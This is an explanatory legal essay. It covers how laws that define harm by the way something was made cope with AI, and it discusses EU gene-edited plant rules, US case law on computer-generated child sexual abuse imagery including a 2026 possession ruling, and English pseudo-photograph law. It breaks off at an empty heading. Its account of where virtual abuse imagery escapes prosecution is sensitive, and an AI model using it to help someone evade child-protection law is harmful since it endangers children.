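# Laws that define harm by how something was made, and what AI changes

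## What it means to define a harm by how it was made

Legal definitions of harm fall into two broad kinds. A process-based rule depends on how something was made or who made it. A result-based rule depends on what the thing is, shows or causes. Most legal systems use both, often in the same statute, and the choice between them rarely mattered while there was only one practical way to get a given result. Artificial intelligence has added other ways in fields as different as photography, chemistry and fraud, and some process-based rules no longer cover the harms that led lawmakers to write them.

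Two pictures that both appear to be photographs of child sexual abuse can be impossible to tell apart, even if an abuser took one with a camera and a computer generated the other without involving any child. In the United States, making, selling or keeping the photograph is a serious crime, but the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban the computer-generated picture merely for looking real. The legal difference depends entirely on the fact that a child was abused to make the photograph.

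An element of a law is a fact that a prosecutor or claimant must prove for that law to apply. If any element is missing, the case fails, however serious the harm. If a statute makes the involvement of a real child an element, it does not cover a picture that involved no real child.

### What a definition can rest on

Lawmakers have several things to choose from when they write the element that does most of the work:

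- The act of making. European Union law on modified crops, which comes up below, depends on the technique the breeder used.
- A listed ingredient or item. The statute names particular substances, organisms or objects, and anything off the list is outside it.
- Resemblance. A forged banknote is criminal because it would pass for a real one.
- Effect. A park by-law might ban any noise that disturbs other visitors, whatever the source.
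- Purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty of 1993, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use.
- The actor's state of mind, which lawyers call intent or *mens rea*. Fraud requires somebody who means to deceive.

Resemblance and effect are result-based, and the act of making is process-based. The others are harder to classify. A list describes a thing's contents, which sounds like a result, but it covers only the contents someone thought to write down. Purpose and state of mind are facts about a person, so they require a person who has them.

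Legislatures can define the same offence in any of these ways. In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) describe how legislatures have defined the crime of possessing burglar's tools. An English act of 1851 listed the forbidden tools. New York covers tools "commonly used" for burglary, and Virginia requires proof that the holder meant to commit burglary. The three laws have the same target but cover different people.

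### Why lawmakers choose the making

Putting a crowbar in a car injures nobody, but it can be an offence. Bystranowski and Mungan call such an offence a "proxy crime", meaning that the conduct is barely wrongful, if at all, and the legislature punishes it to target another wrong that is hard to prove or deter. The practice is old. The English legal philosopher Jeremy Bentham noted that rubbing out the marks on shipwrecked goods had once been a serious crime, because a person who did so probably meant to steal them.

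The most common reason for a law to target a stand-in for a harm, rather than the harm itself, is that the stand-in is easier to prove. A prosecutor who cannot show that an official sold a decision may still be able to show that the official took an illegal gift, because the gift offence does not require proof that the gift bought the decision. A stand-in can also let police act earlier, as when an offence of possessing burglar's tools allows them to step in before a break-in. It can be easier to obey as well. A speed limit stands in for dangerous driving, and a driver can read a speedometer more easily than judge a risk. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), an article on why technology so often unsettles law, adds that a rule-maker may want a rule that is easy to apply for courts as well as for the people it governs.

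Some laws, though, define a harm by how something was made because making it is itself the injury, not a proxy for one. A child suffers when an abuser takes the picture, whether or not anyone ever looks at it.

When a new technology removes the step that a law uses to define a harm, it matters whether that step was a proxy for the harm or the injury itself. If it was a proxy, the harm remains but the rule no longer covers it, so redrafting is fairly easy to justify. If it was the injury, that injury is gone too, and anyone who wants to keep the ban has to find another reason for it, which a court may not accept.

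### Catching too much and too little

A rule that uses a stand-in for a harm can fit that harm badly. It is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that does not cause the harm, and under-inclusive when it leaves out conduct that does. Bennett Moses illustrates both with a standard classroom example, the rule "no vehicles in the park", adopted to cut noise and pollution. If someone invented a bubble car that was silent and clean and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, the rule would ban it for no good reason. But the rule may well allow a noisy, dirty hover car that flies above the park and never drives through it.

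In a similar real case, police in Washington, D.C., acting on an informer's tip, searched the car of a man named Benton and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw and some knotted rope. A court convicted him under a local statute that made it a crime to possess any tool that might reasonably be used in a crime, unless the person could explain it satisfactorily. In 1956 a federal appeals court reversed the conviction and found the statute unconstitutional, because such tools have so many honest uses that possessing them is weak evidence of criminal intent. To deal with this problem, Bystranowski and Mungan would give defendants an affirmative defence, a chance to prove that they had no part in the harm the law is aimed at. The legislature can then adjust how many innocent people the offence catches by setting how strong that proof must be.

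Under-inclusion tends to appear later, when the facts change. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers whose condition limits a major life activity, and the US Supreme Court read "limits" as present tense. Bennett Moses observed in 2007 that the act therefore probably did not apply when an employer turned someone down over a genetic test for a disease that had not yet begun. The definition was not drafted carelessly, since employers had little way of acting on a future disease until such tests existed. Congress dealt with genetic discrimination in a separate statute in 2008.

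Banning the harm directly, by prohibiting noise rather than vehicles, improves the fit but gives up most of the advantage of using a stand-in. Someone now has to decide in every case how much noise is a disturbance, usually only after it has happened. More careful drafting does not avoid the trade-off either. Bennett Moses draws here on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that no wording can be made safe against unforeseeable changes in the world.

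### A worked example: gene-edited plants in Europe

The European Union offers an unusually complete example, unrelated to AI, of what happens to a process-based rule when a new process appears. The rule went to court and then back to the legislature.

Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or the reshuffling of genes. Under its annexes, inserting DNA from outside the organism counts as genetic modification, but in vitro fertilisation does not. Mutagenesis, which changes an organism's DNA without adding foreign DNA, also counts, but the directive exempts it. GMOs that are not exempt need a risk assessment and authorisation, followed by traceability, labelling and monitoring.

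When the directive passed, mutagenesis mostly meant treating plants with radiation or chemicals and keeping whichever random mutants were useful. Breeders later learned to make changes at chosen places in the genome. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations argued that the exemption should not cover these newer methods, and asked France's highest administrative court to strike down the French version of it. They worried mainly about herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. The French government answered that any risk came from how growers farmed the crop, and that directed mutations resemble natural ones.

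The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2018), the Court first held that every product of mutagenesis is a GMO, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter DNA in ways that do not occur naturally. Relying on the directive's preamble, it then limited the exemption to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record, which left the newer methods under the full GMO rules. It reasoned on precautionary grounds that directed changes could produce the same effects as a foreign gene, that the risks "might prove to be similar", and that the new methods could produce modified varieties at a rate and in quantities quite unlike those of the older methods.

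The ruling's critics gave too little credit to its last reason, volume. Volume is a good reason to consider how a plant was made, because nobody can see it by inspecting one plant.

Still, the ruling made legal status depend on how long a technique had been used and on its safety record, with odd results. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the judgment and remarked that "yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO", according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018). Van der Meer, Angenon and colleagues (2021) read the directive differently in *The Status under EU Law of Organisms Developed through Novel Genomic Techniques*, arguing that both the technique and the genetic changes in the resulting organism have to be considered. In a follow-up case, which it summarised in *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), the Court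 decided that long-used methods of random mutagenesis stay exempt when breeders apply them to cells in a dish instead of whole plants.

Enforcement was a worse problem. Breaches of a process-based rule are supposed to be easy to prove, but testing the product sometimes couldn't show that this one had been broken. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a naturally occurring one with the same DNA sequence. In those cases, an inspector would have to rely on paperwork.

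The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that conventional breeders could already have crossed in. It sorts these plants into two categories.

Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must meet criteria of equivalence, which limit the size of certain changes, the number of changes in each protein-coding sequence and the total number in the plant. The limit on the total rises in proportion to the number of genome copies the plant carries. The criteria apply only to the final plant, so changes that a breeder introduced and later removed don't count. Plants that qualify are fully exempt from the GMO rules. All others are category 2 and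 stay under those rules, with some adjustments.

EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the new EU law as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup and away from regulating them by how breeders made them. That is accurate for the law's main rule but overstated, because technique still matters in some cases. Category 1 excludes plants whose intended traits include herbicide tolerance and plants edited to produce a known insecticidal substance. The preamble acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause trouble "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the exclusion applies only to edited ones. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants for now. Seed sellers must label them, and a public database will record the technique used for each one. The remaining rules about technique mostly benefit buyers who care how a plant was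 made.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the judgment. Until then, the old GMO rules govern gene-edited plants. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules for verifying category 1 status.

### How AI breaks a definition

Unlike gene editing, which mostly left the European rule too broad, AI more often leaves a rule too narrow. This happens in three ways.

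AI can remove the step a law bans. An image generator produces a picture without a camera, a child or an adult, consenting or not, so a statute that requires one of them does not apply. AI can also replace a listed ingredient, because software that designs molecules or genetic sequences can design one that works like a listed item but is not on any list. And it can put software where a statute requires a person, which matters for every offence that depends on someone intending, believing or agreeing. If a program generates the false statement or acts on it, the prosecutor may be unable to identify a person with the required state of mind.

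In each case the old definition worked because two facts had always occurred together. Bennett Moses gives the example of the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child had also supplied the egg, so a rule that gave rights to the "mother" needed no further detail. Afterwards these could be two different women, and the word alone didn't make clear which of them had the rights.

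Most rules still apply when technology changes. Bennett Moses recalls Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. A fraudulent letter is still fraudulent if a person uses a chatbot to write it. Problems arise only when a rule requires a fact about how something was made and that fact is missing.

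### When a redraft has held up

Courts can stretch the old words, as the Luxembourg court did in 2018, or legislatures can write new ones, as the EU did in 2026. Passing a statute is not much evidence that it works, and four questions give a better idea of whether a new version has held up:

1. Has it survived challenge in court?
2. Does it reach the new way of making?
3. Has anyone used it, in a prosecution, a lawsuit or a regulator's decision?
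4. Does it leave lawful conduct mostly alone?

A ban on everything that looks like the forbidden thing will cover any new method of making it, but its breadth also invites a constitutional challenge and sweeps in satire, medicine or research. A narrow ban is safer in court but may go unused. A law that nobody has used may also be one that nobody has bothered to challenge, so the fact that it is still in force is weak evidence that it would hold up in court.

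No one can know before July 2028 how the EU's plant regulation will be used or how it will affect honest breeders, but its scope is easier to judge. It excludes animals, fungi and microorganisms, as well as plants made with any editing technique other than the two it names. A breeder who arrives at the same DNA sequence by a third method will still be under the 2001 directive.

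## Computer-made sexual images of children in United States law

American law treats a sexual image of a child in one of two ways, depending on whether a real child took part in making it. If one did, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it is a crime to sell it or even to keep a copy at home. If none did, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the image is obscene, which is a question about what it shows. The first rule is process-based and the second is result-based. The Supreme Court settled most of this between 1969 and 2008, and lower courts are now applying it to images that people make with AI. In December 2026 the position was roughly this:

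| | Making, sending or receiving it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| A real child took part | Crime | Crime |
| No real child, but the image is obscene | Crime | Crime under the federal statute, but one appeals court has held that the Constitution protects it |
| No real child, and not obscene | Protected speech | Protected speech |

Altered photographs of real, identifiable children come under a separate provision, which the Supreme Court has never reviewed.

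### Obscenity and the home

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court has long held that obscenity falls outside it. The current test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if a prosecutor can show all of the following:

1. The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
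2. The work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines.
3. Taken as a whole, the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The obscenity test doesn't depend on how a work was made or whether the people in it exist, so a drawing can be obscene. But the outcome is hard to predict, because juries in two towns can disagree about the same picture. A work with serious value is not obscene, however offensive people find it.

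Obscenity law also has an exception for the home that predates the *Miller* test. Agents searching a Georgia man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and the state convicted him of possessing obscene matter. It argued that if obscenity is unprotected, a state can ban owning it just as it bans owning other harmful things.

In *Stanley v. Georgia*, Marshall (1969) wrote for the Supreme Court that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Nearly all the earlier cases had concerned people who sold, mailed or displayed it. Georgia argued that it was protecting the man's mind, and Marshall replied that a state has no power to control private thoughts. Georgia also argued that such material might lead to sexual violence. Marshall saw little evidence of that, and compared the argument to banning chemistry books because a reader might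 use one to make homemade spirits.

Finally, Georgia argued that it needed the possession offence because intent to distribute is hard to prove, which is the usual justification for a proxy crime. Marshall wrote that even if the difficulty were real, a state could not restrict so basic a right to make its other criminal laws easier to administer. In a footnote, though, he said that "compelling reasons" might justify a ban on possessing other kinds of printed or filmed material.

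### Why a real child changes the rule

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court created a separate category for images of real children. Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookshop, had sold two films to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under a New York law that banned distributing sexual performances by children under sixteen, whether or not the material was obscene.

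The Court upheld the conviction and gave five reasons for treating such material differently:

- The state has an interest "of surpassing importance" in preventing the sexual abuse of children.
- A film is a permanent record of the abuse, and its circulation harms the child again.
- Sales give abusers a financial motive to make more.
- The material has almost no value as expression.
- Excluding it from protection fits the way the Court had treated other categories of speech.

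The first three depend on a child having taken part. The Court noted that a film-maker with a serious purpose could cast a young-looking adult instead. In *Ferber*, the Court treated making the material as the injury itself, not as a sign of later harm.

*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the reasoning to the home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court found the difference obvious, because Georgia had wanted to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio wanted to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for them. The Court also mentioned evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to seduce them, a point the government later returned to.

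### The 1996 Act and the 2002 ruling

Congress first legislated on the subject in 1977. It dropped the requirement of obscenity in 1984 because of *Ferber* and banned possession in 1990 because of *Osborne*. Throughout this period, a prosecutor had to prove that a real child was in the picture.

In 1996 Congress, worried about computer graphics, passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the ban to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Act also covered material advertised or presented in a way that conveyed the impression that it showed a minor. The maximum penalty for a first offence was fifteen years for distribution and five for possession. A distributor could avoid conviction by proving that every performer was an adult and that he had not marketed the material as showing children. The Act had no equivalent defence for someone whose images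 came entirely from a computer.

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult film industry, sued together with a publisher of a book on nudism, a painter and a photographer. A federal trial court sided with the government, but an appeals court reversed. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down both clauses.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion found that the Act fit neither of the two existing exceptions to free speech, obscenity and child pornography. It did not fit the first because a prosecutor did not have to prove any part of the *Miller* test. It did not fit the second because *Ferber* had justified that exception by the abuse involved in production. Kennedy also worried about the Act's breadth. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, he said it might cover a picture in a psychology manual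 and films such as *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic*.

That left the harms Congress had in mind when it passed the Act. Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, set them out in the government's brief, and Kennedy answered each one:

- Abusers use such pictures to persuade children that sexual activity is normal, and a computer-made picture would work as well as a photograph. Kennedy replied that abusers also use cartoons and candy, and that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it might reach children.
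- The pictures whet abusers' appetites. Kennedy said that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any actual abuse.
- Virtual images help to keep the market for real ones alive, because people exchange one for the other. Kennedy found this implausible. If the two were interchangeable, nobody would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer image would do.
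- As the technology improves, prosecutors will be unable to prove that any child is real. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

The market answer is the weakest. It works if virtual images compete with real ones, but Congress had heard evidence that people trade virtual images for real ones. In that case, more virtual images could increase demand for photographs of abuse.

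Four justices were uneasy about the last answer, on proof. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the ban could not cover films with young-looking adult actors, but would have kept it for images made entirely by computer. In her opinion, reproduced by the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute, she read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which would leave out cartoons and statues. She accepted that perhaps no defendant had yet escaped conviction by claiming that real images were computer-made, but thought Congress need not wait for that to happen. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined that part of her opinion.

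Justice Clarence Thomas voted to strike down the Act. But he wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category of 'lawful speech'" if technology ever prevented it from enforcing the laws against real abuse images.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which had filed a brief in the case, had a more basic objection. Its *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* quotes staff attorney Ann Brick, who said the law punished the expression of ideas instead of the abuse of children.

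### Congress's 2003 redraft

Congress replied within about a year with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which took two different approaches to the same images.

The first was to use the exception for obscenity. A new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers any obscene visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings and computer-generated pictures. The minor need not exist. One part of the section punishes producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, and another punishes possessing it. Milstead concluded in an early law review analysis, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, that this was the only route the Court had left open, and noted that lawmakers doubted it would be enough.

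Congress included a fallback in section 1466A. For the most explicit depictions, a prosecutor can skip the community-standards and offensiveness parts of the *Miller* test and prove only that the work lacks serious value. A federal trial court in Iowa held this version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008). The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama rejected a similar challenge in *United States v. Dean* (2011).

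The second approach kept the idea of resemblance but narrowed it. Congress replaced "appears to be" with a definition close to O'Connor's, so child pornography now includes a computer image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows a real child. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and it does not require the image to be obscene.

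On its own, a ban on images that look real would repeat the mistake of 1996, so Congress widened the defence. Once the prosecution proves that an image looks real, the defendant can now escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make it. The defence applies to possession as well as distribution, and is close to the affirmative defence that Bystranowski and Mungan recommend for proxy crimes.

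The defence makes the new definition much easier to justify than the old one, but Kennedy had warned in 2002 that requiring speakers to prove their speech is lawful or face a felony conviction raises serious constitutional difficulties. Someone who generated an image may also be able to show how it was made, while someone who downloaded it usually doesn't know where it came from and would struggle to use the defence. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether this definition and its defence are constitutional.

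### Offering an image as real

The PROTECT Act also made it a crime to advertise, offer or ask for material in a way that reflects a belief that it shows a real child, or that is meant to make someone else believe it does. The Supreme Court upheld this provision by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The defendant had offered abuse images to an undercover agent in an internet chat room.

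Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. A person who offers a picture as real is guilty even if the picture is virtual or does not exist. The crime depends on what the speaker believes or wants the listener to believe, so prosecutors do not have to prove how the image was made.

Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that this let prosecutors punish people for dealing in images that the 2002 ruling protects. Scalia replied that the statute does not apply to anyone who offers a virtual image as virtual. That answers most of the objection, but it also limits the offence. It covers a seller who passes off AI images as photographs, but a seller who labels them honestly commits a crime only if the images are obscene.

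### *Anderegg* and possession at home

A case about AI images brought the home-possession question raised by the 2003 redraft to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and separately with transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen. They conceded that no image in the charges showed an actual child or could be linked to one.

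The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026, a unanimous panel upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg*, with Lee (2026) writing the opinion.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. Federal crimes normally need some link to interstate commerce, and prosecutors said this link took the case beyond mere possession. Lee answered that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The later rulings that narrowed *Stanley* involved people who had imported, transported or sold obscene material, whereas prosecutors had admitted at oral argument that the possession charge against Anderegg relied solely on what he kept at home.

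They also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material involving adults. A sentence in *Williams* uses those words, but Lee read it as loosely describing the difference between obscenity and CSAM. The decision in *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not what they showed.

The remaining issue was Marshall's footnote about compelling reasons. The government offered four: grooming, the risk that such images make abuse seem normal, the market for real images, and the difficulty of proof. Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002. The 2002 opinion had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but Lee compared the government's 2025 brief with its brief in the earlier case and found the same arguments. The research the panel reviewed was inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission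 found that 43.9 per cent of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct. The Commission had said in an earlier report that most research does not show that viewing such material causes people to commit sexual offences when other risk factors are absent.

Section 1466A covers only obscene images, unlike the Act that the Court struck down in 2002, and this difference might have helped the government. Lee acknowledged it but thought it didn't matter, since *Stanley* protects obscenity at home. The obscenity requirement that made the redraft constitutional for distribution therefore also brought it within the home exception. Congress could hardly have avoided this by better drafting, because a law without the requirement would have conflicted with the 2002 ruling.

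The decision holds the possession offence unconstitutional only as applied to what Anderegg kept at home. The other three charges remain, including the more serious ones. A first conviction for producing or distributing under section 1466A carries five to twenty years in prison, while possession has no minimum sentence.

It is unclear whether someone who generates an obscene image at home and never sends it to anyone can be punished for making it. The producing charge seems to cover that person, even though keeping the image is protected. Marshall's concern for private thought is a reason to protect making it too, but the Supreme Court has said that the right to possess obscene material does not include a right to acquire it. Lee did not have to decide this because only the possession charge was on appeal.

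Lee wrote a separate concurrence saying that lower courts would benefit from further Supreme Court guidance if a suitable case arose. Judge Joshua Kolar joined it, but Judge Doris Pryor did not. Lee quoted O'Connor's and Thomas's 2002 warnings and suggested that the situation they described may now exist.

The government had ninety days from the judgment, until 23 November 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review it, unless it sought a rehearing or an extension. In early December there was no public sign of a rehearing or a petition. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, says the case shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated material on this scale, and that its reasons should be reconsidered. Wilder (2024),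 in *Virtual Vice*, had already called that reassessment urgent.

### Receipt is different

Ten months before *Anderegg*, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction under the same section in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). Officers had found three obscene cartoon images on Seaton's computer, along with many deleted images of real children. A jury convicted him of receiving the cartoons and of possessing the CSAM. Seaton argued that the conviction for the cartoons was unconstitutional because they showed no real child.

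The court rejected this argument in one paragraph. The First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and the 2002 ruling concerned a law that did not require the images to be obscene. The opinion does not mention *Stanley*.

The two outcomes are compatible. Seaton was convicted of receiving images, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to extend *Stanley* to the movement of obscene material. The Fourth Circuit had upheld a conviction for receiving obscene cartoons in 2008. The Eighth Circuit upheld the possession offence in *United States v. Buie* in 2019, but the defendant there argued that the offence was invalid in general, whereas Anderegg argued only that it could not apply to him.

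In practice, the distinction may matter more to defendants than to prosecutors. Anyone who has an obscene image at home either made it or got it from someone, and section 1466A punishes both. But prosecutors lose the easier charge of possession, which doesn't require them to prove how the image got there.

The Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing in December 2025, and the following March Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The case would be poorly suited to providing the guidance that Lee wants, because it concerns a hand-drawn cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph and so does not raise the problem of telling real victims from synthetic ones.

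### What it means for state laws

A Seventh Circuit decision binds the federal trial courts in its three states. Other federal courts and all state courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. It still matters, because many states have passed their own laws on AI images, and some copied Congress's approach.

In 2025, Texas made it a crime to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, including cartoons and AI images. *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), by the Texas radio station WBAP, describes the Seventh Circuit's ruling as a potential constitutional test for the Texas law.

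California faced the objection before its law passed. AB 1831 covered AI images only if they met the state's definition of obscenity, which tracks *Miller*. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* cited *Stanley* as the problem with this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

North Carolina has also amended its exploitation laws to deal with AI images. A state may ban the distribution of obscenity but not its private possession, according to a guide from the UNC School of Government. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025) reports a state supreme court ruling that Colorado's old statute did not cover even AI-altered pictures of real classmates.

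State legislators face the same choice as Congress. A ban on possessing virtual images conflicts with the 2002 ruling if it does not require obscenity, and with *Stanley* if it does and the images are at home. Bans on making, selling and sending obscene virtual images are much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

### The enforcement argument and the free-speech reply

The best argument for banning virtual images outright is that they make it harder to find real children. The difficulty starts before any trial, because online services have to report apparent CSAM, in practice to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects platforms to report real and synthetic images alike rather than try to sort them by constitutional category. Someone then has to work out whether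 there is a child to rescue, and time spent looking for a child who does not exist is taken from the search for real ones. Lee's concurrence cites the clearing house's testimony about this burden, along with a warning that abusers may disguise photographs of real children as computer images.

If jurors can no longer tell a photograph from a generated image, a defendant who has photographs of real abuse may claim that they are generated, and the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they are real. The Senate's report on the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 predicted this problem. Justice Thomas wrote in 2002 that, if it arose, the Constitution might allow the government to restrict some generated images.

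The legal part of the free-speech reply is the principle that both Marshall and Kennedy relied on. A right that disappears whenever it inconveniences the police does not protect much, and the reasoning behind the ban would also allow a government to ban lawful writing because it resembles threats or fraud. An essay from the Cato Institute says that the 2002 ruling reaffirmed the traditional view that such material is illegal because children are abused to produce it. On that view, the reason for the ban does not apply to pictures made without a child.

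Reports to the clearing house come from images that people upload or send. Section 1466A already allows prosecutors to act against those images if they are obscene, as most realistic depictions of child abuse probably are. An image that stays on one person's computer does not generate a report, so banning home possession would do little to reduce the number of synthetic images that investigators have to sort through.

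This reply is persuasive on reports but weaker on proof at trial, because possessing real CSAM at home is a crime and the defence that an image is synthetic will become more plausible as generators improve. But the government has yet to show that this defence is succeeding. In *Anderegg* it argued that proof was becoming harder, as it did in the 2002 case it lost. A record of failed prosecutions over images of real children would be new evidence, and would fit the opening that Thomas described much better than another prediction.

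*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a law review note, proposes a new justification for the ban, based on human dignity, instead of repairing the old one. The ban would then not depend on whether a child took part. But no Supreme Court majority has accepted a dignity justification in this area, and supporters would have to explain why it applies only to images of children.

### Training data

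In his concurrence, Lee also makes an argument that the government had not made. He suggests that if developers or users want abuse images to train on, the market for AI-generated images could increase demand for real ones, which is the harm that justified the ban on home possession in *Osborne*. He cites a 2026 article in which the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel reports that a major dataset used to train image generators contained hundreds of CSAM images. The virtual images that the Court considered in 2002 had no such connection to real abuse.

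This would make the definition depend again on how the image was made, though at an earlier stage. No child took part in producing the picture itself, but children may have suffered in producing the material used to build the tool that made it. The argument has two versions, one stronger than the other.

One argument, about the market, depends on the factual claim that people seek out real abuse images to train models, which would have to be proved. Hundreds of images that a company collected by accident while gathering pictures from the web in bulk do not prove it, because nobody paid for them or asked for them. The argument is much stronger against a person who deliberately trains a model on such images, but that person is already guilty of possessing CSAM without any new theory.

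The other version of the argument starts from *Ferber*, which held that circulating a film of abuse harms the child again. One could say that a model trained on the film keeps using it. But a generated picture is not a copy of any one photograph, and a child whose photograph was among hundreds in an enormous dataset has a weaker claim to be the subject of a given output than a child who appears in it. Courts would also have to decide whether a person who used the model needed to know what was in its training data, which few users know.

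Lee reached no conclusion because the record in *Anderegg* was not enough to evaluate the question. If a court accepted the argument, a prosecutor would have to prove what a developer had trained the model on, and two identical pictures could have different legal status because one developer had filtered its data and the other had not.

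## Britain and Canada: judging an image by what it shows

English law treats a computer-made image that looks like an indecent photograph of a child almost exactly as it treats a real one. Making, sending or keeping either is a crime, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that the child exists or that the image is obscene. Parliament adopted this rule in 1994, two years before Congress passed the similar ban that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Free Speech Coalition*. Canada's law also covers drawings and some written material. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2001 but added exceptions for private material.

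### The pseudo-photograph

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally defined its offence by how an image was made. Its long title refers to preventing "the exploitation of children by making indecent photographs of them", and the original offence was to take such a photograph or allow someone else to take it. A person who assembled a picture on a computer had not taken a photograph of anyone.

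The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 added the words "or to make" to the offence and extended it to the "pseudo-photograph". The 1978 Act now defines this as an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. Under another provision, as the solicitor Helen Holder explains, the law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression even though some of the physical features are an adult's.

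The offence therefore requires neither a camera nor a real child. The image must still be indecent, but that is a lower bar than obscenity in American law. Jurors apply ordinary standards of propriety, and an image can be indecent even if it has serious artistic value. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988) that a photographer's motive has no bearing on whether the photograph is indecent. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing an image and five for possessing one.

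An image must look like a photograph to count as a pseudo-photograph, as *Goodland v DPP* showed. According to Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, magistrates in Bristol convicted a man who had taped part of a photograph of a naked body onto a photograph of a girl of about ten. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2000 because the item was plainly two pieces of paper stuck together. It added that a photocopy of the same collage might well be a pseudo-photograph.

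### Drawings and cartoons

Images that nobody would take for photographs come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. A prosecutor must prove three things:

1. The image is pornographic, meaning that someone must have produced it mainly for sexual arousal.
2. It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.
3. It focuses on a child's genitals or anal region, or shows one of a list of sexual acts.

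The offence can involve an imaginary child. The maximum sentence is three years, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to each prosecution. The offence applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland.

The requirements are stricter than for pseudo-photographs because the justification is weaker. A drawing does not hamper the search for real victims, and nobody can pass off a photograph of real abuse as a cartoon.

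### AI images in court

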